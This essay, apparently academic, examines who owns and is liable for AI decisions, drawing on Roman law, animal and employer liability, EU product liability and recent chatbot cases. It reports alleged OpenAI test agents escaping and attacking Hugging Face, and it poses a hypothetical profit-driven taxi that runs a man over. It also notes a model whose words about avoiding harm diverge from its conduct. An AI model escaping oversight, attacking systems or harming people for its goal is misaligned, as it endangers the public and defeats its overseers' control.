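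Suppose the approach works, and Claude declines to help with a fraud because it gives weight to the victims' interests, as Askell and colleagues wrote that it should. The decision then expresses their judgement, so Anthropic has a better claim to own it than a company that only owned the computers. But their document is also meant to produce good decisions in situations they did not foresee. In those cases Anthropic would own the general values but would not have made the particular judgement, much as a teacher might share a former student's values without having made the student's decisions. A hospital that licensed the model would have even less claim to the decision, unless its staff had read the document and agreed with it.

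### Whether the decision could be the machine's own

If a decision expresses a judgement that no human made, perhaps it belongs to the machine. Drawing partly on Johannes Himmelreich's work, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish two kinds of agent. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral considerations and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks usually assume that autonomous machines are minimal agents and organisations are moral agents, but they also explore the opposite possibility.

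The triage program is barely a minimal agent. It only produces a list, and supposing that it wants something would not help us predict its rankings. The intentional stance is more useful for a language model that works towards a goal for hours and changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. Dennett thought that if this stance reliably predicts what a thing does, the thing really has beliefs and desires. Others think he confused a useful way of talking about a thing with the thing having a mind.

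Christian List compares intelligent machines with companies and other group agents. If the ability to make moral judgements and act on them can make a company fit to bear responsibility, he sees no reason in principle why it could not do the same for a machine. On this view, moral agency depends on a machine's abilities, so a machine would not become a moral agent just because no human owned its decision.

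In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Altehenger, Menges and Schulte think some realistic machines already meet the conditions for one kind of blame, or soon will. They compare two taxi drivers who care only about profit. Travis, a human, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, detects a man in the same position, calculates that running him over is most efficient, and does so. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's act likewise shows a lack of good will, since it happened partly because Tesber has no desire to do what is right.

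They limit this claim to attributability, so Tesber need not deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation. They think blaming it could still serve a purpose, since people can use blame to protest, show what they value and start a conversation with others about what happened.

A lack of good will is probably not enough, even for this kind of blame. A shark that attacks a swimmer also has no desire to do what is right, and this helps explain the attack, but few people would call the shark ruthless. Travis seems different because he could have understood why the man's life mattered and did not care. To treat Tesber like Travis and not like the shark, we need some reason to think it could have understood this too.

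A model that can explain why an action would harm someone is a better candidate than Tesber, but the UK investigation shows how hard it would be to tell what such a model values. Its answers suggest that it cares about not harming people, but its conduct suggests that it does not care enough. With a person, we could look for regret or an effort to do better. A model's apology might come from the same process as its earlier answers and tell us just as little about what it will do.

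Even if a machine did own a decision, the people around it would still own theirs. A manager who knowingly put Tesber on the road would own the decision to let a taxi that cared only about profit drive near people. In the triage case, the engineers, the managers and the nurse each own part of what happened. The weight the program gives to signs of poverty may not reflect anyone's judgement, since no engineer chose it, no manager knew about it, and the program has no view about whether it is fair.

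## Why the law makes owners pay for what they did not control

A court could order the hospital to compensate the dead patient's family even if nobody at the hospital judged that he should wait. Lawmakers have often made people liable for harmful decisions they neither made nor could have prevented. They did this for harm done by enslaved people, animals and employees long before machines could learn.

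### Enslaved people in Roman law

Roman law treated an enslaved man as property, but he could damage things and make agreements. Roman lawyers therefore had to decide what an owner owed for acts the enslaved man had chosen himself.

In Roman law, if an enslaved man smashed a neighbour's wine jars, the neighbour could sue the owner, who had to either pay for the damage or hand the man over, which lawyers call noxal surrender. Being able to sue the owner gave the neighbour a useful claim, since an enslaved person had no property to pay with. The jurist Gaius justified the owner's choice by saying it would be unjust for owners to lose more than the slaves' own bodies because of the slaves' wrongdoing. An owner who knew what the man was doing and could have stopped him had to pay in full and could not hand him over instead.

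Liability also followed the wrongdoer. If the owner sold him before the neighbour sued, the buyer had to pay or surrender him, even though the buyer had no control over the act and might not have met the man when he smashed the jars.

For contracts, the owner's liability depended on how far he had involved himself. Many owners let an enslaved person manage a fund, the *peculium*, which could include money, tools or a shop. The owner kept legal title to it.

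| What the owner had done | What a creditor could claim from the owner |
|---|---|
| Allowed the fund | The value of the fund, after subtracting what the enslaved person owed the owner |
| Knew that the enslaved person was trading with the fund | A proportionate share of the trading assets, with no priority for the owner's own claims |
| Put the enslaved person in charge of a business | The whole debt, if the contract was part of the job |
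| Authorised the contract | The whole debt |

Suppose an enslaved shopkeeper had a fund of 1,000 coins and owed his owner 200 and a wine merchant 1,500. If the owner had done no more than allow the fund, the merchant could recover 800, the fund minus the debt to the owner, plus any further gain the owner had made from the deal. The cap let owners profit from trade they did not supervise without risking everything they had.

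The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital *peculium* for robots, a fund that would pay for the obligations they incur. Limiting liability to such a fund works better for contracts than for accidents, because a merchant can ask about the fund before making a sale, but a pedestrian cannot check a delivery robot's fund before it runs into her.

### Animals with known habits

The Romans also let the owner of an ox or a horse surrender the animal instead of paying for the damage it did. English law puts more weight on what the keeper knew. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully he keeps it. Under the traditional rule for dogs and horses, a keeper who had not been careless was liable only if he knew that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency, such as biting strangers. The Animals Act 1971, which replaced that rule, defines a keeper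 as someone who owns or possesses the animal, so a person can be liable for an animal they do not own.

The knowledge that makes a keeper liable can be very general. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses at night. They broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car and badly injured the driver. The trial judge found no fault with the fencing. By three votes to two, the House of Lords still held the keepers liable because they knew that horses behave dangerously when they panic. The keepers did not know what would frighten the horses that night and had no control over them once they bolted.

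This rule assumes that keepers can decide whether to have the animal and where to put it. It is justified because they knowingly expose other people to danger. Once the nurses have reported that the triage program underrates patients on certain heart drugs, the hospital's managers are like the keeper of a dog that has already bitten someone. Many American states go further and make a dog's owner pay even for the first bite.

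### Employees and the right to control them

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even though it does not own them, but usually not for wrongs committed by independent contractors. To tell the two apart, judges traditionally asked whether the employer had the right to control how the person did the work. An employer with that right was liable even if it never used it.

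This test was awkward to apply to hospitals, because a hospital's governors cannot tell a surgeon how to operate. In 1909, in a case against St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, the English Court of Appeal decided, partly for this reason, that a hospital was not liable for the carelessness of professional staff during an operation. By 1951 the court had changed its approach. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. The hospital had to pay, although no manager could have directed the treatment.

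Lord Phillips, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in 2012 that control now means the employer can direct what employees do, not how they do it. He gave other reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. Employers are more likely to be able to pay and to have insurance, the employee is working on their behalf, and employers created the risk by giving the employee the job.

The hospital would therefore have to compensate the family if the triage nurse was careless. If she took proper care, the family gets nothing under this rule, because an employer pays only for wrongs its employees commit. The program is not an employee, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to be careless.

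### Makers who can still send updates

Under product liability law, European manufacturers have had to pay since 1985 for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly applies this rule to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

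A maker could previously escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within the "manufacturer's control". Article 4 defines that term. A product is within the manufacturer's control in either of these situations:

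- The manufacturer "performs or, with regard to actions of a third party, authorises or consents to" one of two things. One is "the integration, inter-connection or supply of a component, including software updates or upgrades". The other is "the modification of the product, including substantial modifications".
- The manufacturer "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", whether "themselves or via a third party".

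The second situation requires only that the vendor have the power to change the product. A vendor that could send the hospital an update has control in this sense, even if none of its engineers has looked at the program for years and it does not know what the program will do with a particular patient. But the power has to be real, so if the vendor supplies a safety update and the hospital fails to install it, the vendor is not liable for the harm the update would have prevented.

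The family would still have to show that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A program that makes fewer dangerous errors than nurses might meet that standard and still have misranked the patient who died. Judges may presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. In most countries, makers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

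The directive does not usually make a hospital pay for a program it merely uses, but national law may. In 2000 a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a thirteen-year-old boy during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon. The hospital had chosen the mattress but had not made it. French law makes public hospitals pay for harm from defective equipment even when they are not at fault, so the hospital's liability did not depend on whether anyone there could have detected the defect. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that France could keep this rule as long as the manufacturer could also be liable.

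In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue over someone's carelessness with an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The family must rely on national law if they claim that hospital managers used the program carelessly.

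### Companies whose software misinforms people

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for them up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy, which was on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

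The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this a remarkable submission and said the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It made no difference who owned or had built the software. Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, so the case does not establish that companies are automatically liable for their chatbots, though it is often cited that way. The airline controlled what was on its website and could have corrected it.

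In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues for a broader rule in which the law treats an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then answer for a machine's summaries, contracts and advice as it would for an employee's. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to replace people with machines to avoid liability. Courts applying it would still need a standard for the machine's conduct, and could ask whether a human who did the same thing in the same job would have been careless.

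A German case went further than *Moffatt*. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, an answer generated by Google's software, which said the publisher was known for dubious practices. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated firms. On 28 May the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction ordering Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publisher received no damages.

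Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because they regarded the overview as Google's own statement. The software had worded it, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms, and that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. The publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, because they had not made the statement. An order of this kind does not require fault.

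Under the German doctrine of making content one's own, judges ask whether a reasonable user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content. This differs from decision ownership, despite the doctrine's name. Nobody at Google had judged the publisher to be dishonest. Google's control was also general, since it could change the algorithms and add checks but had not chosen this answer.

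Vetrugno concludes prematurely that any company that places such a system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Munich judges also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice. A court in Hamm reached a similar result under competition law, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to hear an appeal in that case.

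### Who answers for AI agents in the United States

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

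The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has been open about the attack and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The case is at its earliest stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

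OpenAI could not defend itself simply by saying that it had lost control of the agents, because losing control of them is part of what California accuses it of. The state uses the reasoning of the tracing principle, describing the attack as entirely foreseeable from OpenAI's earlier choices. Florida's suit about ChatGPT pleads strict liability as well as negligence (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On the strict liability claim, Florida would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

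American officials and lawyers disagree about how well existing law covers AI agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Trump administration's view that the threat of lawsuits will keep AI safer than new rules would. But the main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it should be held responsible. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that no one may be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in existing law, especially for developers.

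Members of Congress have proposed two liability rules for AI developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. The difference matters if even careful developers cannot make agents safe. Because of that possibility, Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework.

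American courts already impose strict liability for some activities that remain very dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. They are less willing to do so when an activity is common. This may count against applying strict liability to AI agents, which more businesses use every month.

### What can justify liability without control

Lawyers and economists have justified these rules on several grounds, some of which apply even when the person who pays had no control.

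| Justification | Why this party should pay | Control it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | It could have prevented this harm | Power over the harmful event |
| Creation of risk | It exposed other people to the danger | Power to start or stop the activity |
| Cheapest avoidance | It can make such accidents rarer at the lowest cost | Power over how often they happen |
| Benefit | It gains from the activity | None |
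| Spreading of losses | It can divide the cost among many people | None |

The classic case on risk is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts they found underneath, and the water burst through into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless and knew nothing about the shafts, but he had to pay because he had brought a dangerous quantity of water onto his land for his own purposes. He could choose whether to have a reservoir, but that gave him far less than full control over the flood.

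Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place liability on whoever can prevent the accidents most cheaply. Suppose a fault in the triage program causes injuries costing 500,000 a year. The vendor could correct the fault for 50,000 a year, while the hospital could pay nurses 200,000 a year to recheck the affected patients. The vendor will make the correction if it is liable, but a liable hospital may pay for the rechecks instead, unless it can persuade the vendor to correct the fault.

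Now suppose the hospital cannot recheck the patients and the only correction costs 900,000. A liable vendor would leave the fault alone and pay the 500,000. This is not careless under the American judge Learned Hand's test, which defines carelessness as omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The vendor still has to pay, which gives it a reason to look for a cheaper correction, or to sell fewer copies if the program is not worth the injuries.

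A company can spread the cost of an accident even if it had no control over it. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that such an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public. A judgment of €2 million might ruin a family or a small clinic, but a vendor with 4,000 customers could cover it by adding €500 to each licence. New Zealand spreads the cost of injuries without needing a defendant, through a public scheme that pays accident victims regardless of fault.

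Benefit can also be a reason to hold owners responsible for what they did not control, and it supports a duty to pay better than it supports blame, which is how Gong uses it. But it does not explain every rule. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a charity liable for an employee's abuse of children in its care, although it had checked his references and made no profit. The judges relied mainly on the risk the charity had created by giving him so much power over the children.

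Because the grounds for liability differ, a judgment against an owner may reveal nothing about control or blame. An insurance company pays for a crash it did not cause because it sold a policy. The Besançon hospital had to pay because French law assigns such losses to public hospitals. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal had to find negligence, among other things. Anyone arguing from liability to blame therefore has to check which rule the court applied. Even a finding of negligence shows only that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the tribunal found Air Canada negligent even though the company did not decide what its chatbot would tell Moffatt.

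### Whether it is fair

The usual argument that it is fair to make an owner pay for harm she could not prevent, even if she took every precaution, is that somebody has to bear the loss. If she doesn't, the injured person must, and he usually had even less control and gained nothing from the activity. Having to pay compensation also doesn't necessarily mean that the owner did anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case of 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The judges agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

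This reply shows that the victim has no special reason to bear the loss, but not why the owner should bear it instead of, say, taxpayers. That takes a further reason, such as the owner's profit or the risk she created. Honoré offered one in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He argued that people get credit for good outcomes that depend partly on luck, such as a business that happens to succeed, so they should also bear the bad ones. He thought this fair as long as a person is capable enough to come out ahead in the long run.

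The objection is stronger when a single loss could ruin someone who did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance or a cap like the *peculium* can limit what the owner loses, although a cap leaves the victim with the rest of the loss. The reply fails entirely for criminal punishment. A prison sentence does not move a loss from one person to another, so the need for somebody to bear the loss cannot justify imprisoning a blameless owner.

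### Replacing gaps with overlapping duties

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025), by Bart Custers, Henning Lahmann and Benjamyn Scott of Leiden University, proposes a different way of sharing these costs. They define a liability gap as a case where the law's allocation of liability does not match people's moral responsibilities. The law may hold the wrong person liable, or no one at all. Several parties may also escape liability by blaming one another or by choosing whichever country's law suits them best. If lightning strikes someone, there is no gap, even though nobody is liable, because nobody should be.

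Their main example is a self-learning drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can reply that the drone did exactly what it should have done. Custers and colleagues argue that design, deployment and use overlap for such machines, since developers keep updating them and users supply data that improves them. They would change the law in several ways:

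- Everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove that they had no control whatsoever.
- Each party would pay in proportion to its control or influence.
- Someone who could spot a problem but not solve it would have a duty to report it to those who could.
- Everyone involved would owe fiduciary duties, the demanding duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client.

The duty to report fits the triage case well. The nurses could not fix the way the program handled heart drugs, but they could report the fault to the managers, who could tell the vendor. The proposal would also discourage the managers from treating the program as entirely the vendor's business.

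Dividing liability by control can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a court sets the family's loss at 1,000,000 and assigns 60% to the vendor, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the maker of a faulty monitor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the family gets 400,000. Where the existing rule of joint and several liability applies, the family could collect the whole sum from the hospital. Custers and colleagues recognise that suing ten parties costs more than suing one, and want court procedure changed to address this. They also concede that their approach could discourage innovation. They saw the proposed AI Liability Directive as a step towards their approach, but a month after they published, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

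Imposing fiduciary duties would require deciding whom each party must be loyal to. A lawyer has a client, but a vendor has customers, shareholders and patients it will never meet, and their interests can conflict. The duties would also make people liable for taking too little care, which would not help a patient who was harmed even though everyone took enough.

The proposal is least convincing where nobody could have prevented the harm. Custers and colleagues suggest that liability in such cases could be based on benefit. But they also hold that benefit, like their other grounds for liability, presupposes some control, and that people should be liable only to the extent that they had it. If the drone's operator profited from the flight but had no influence over the crash, the operator could be liable under the first claim but not the second. To guarantee compensation for the person on the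 ground, the proposal would have to let benefit justify liability by itself or have a common fund pay for the injury.
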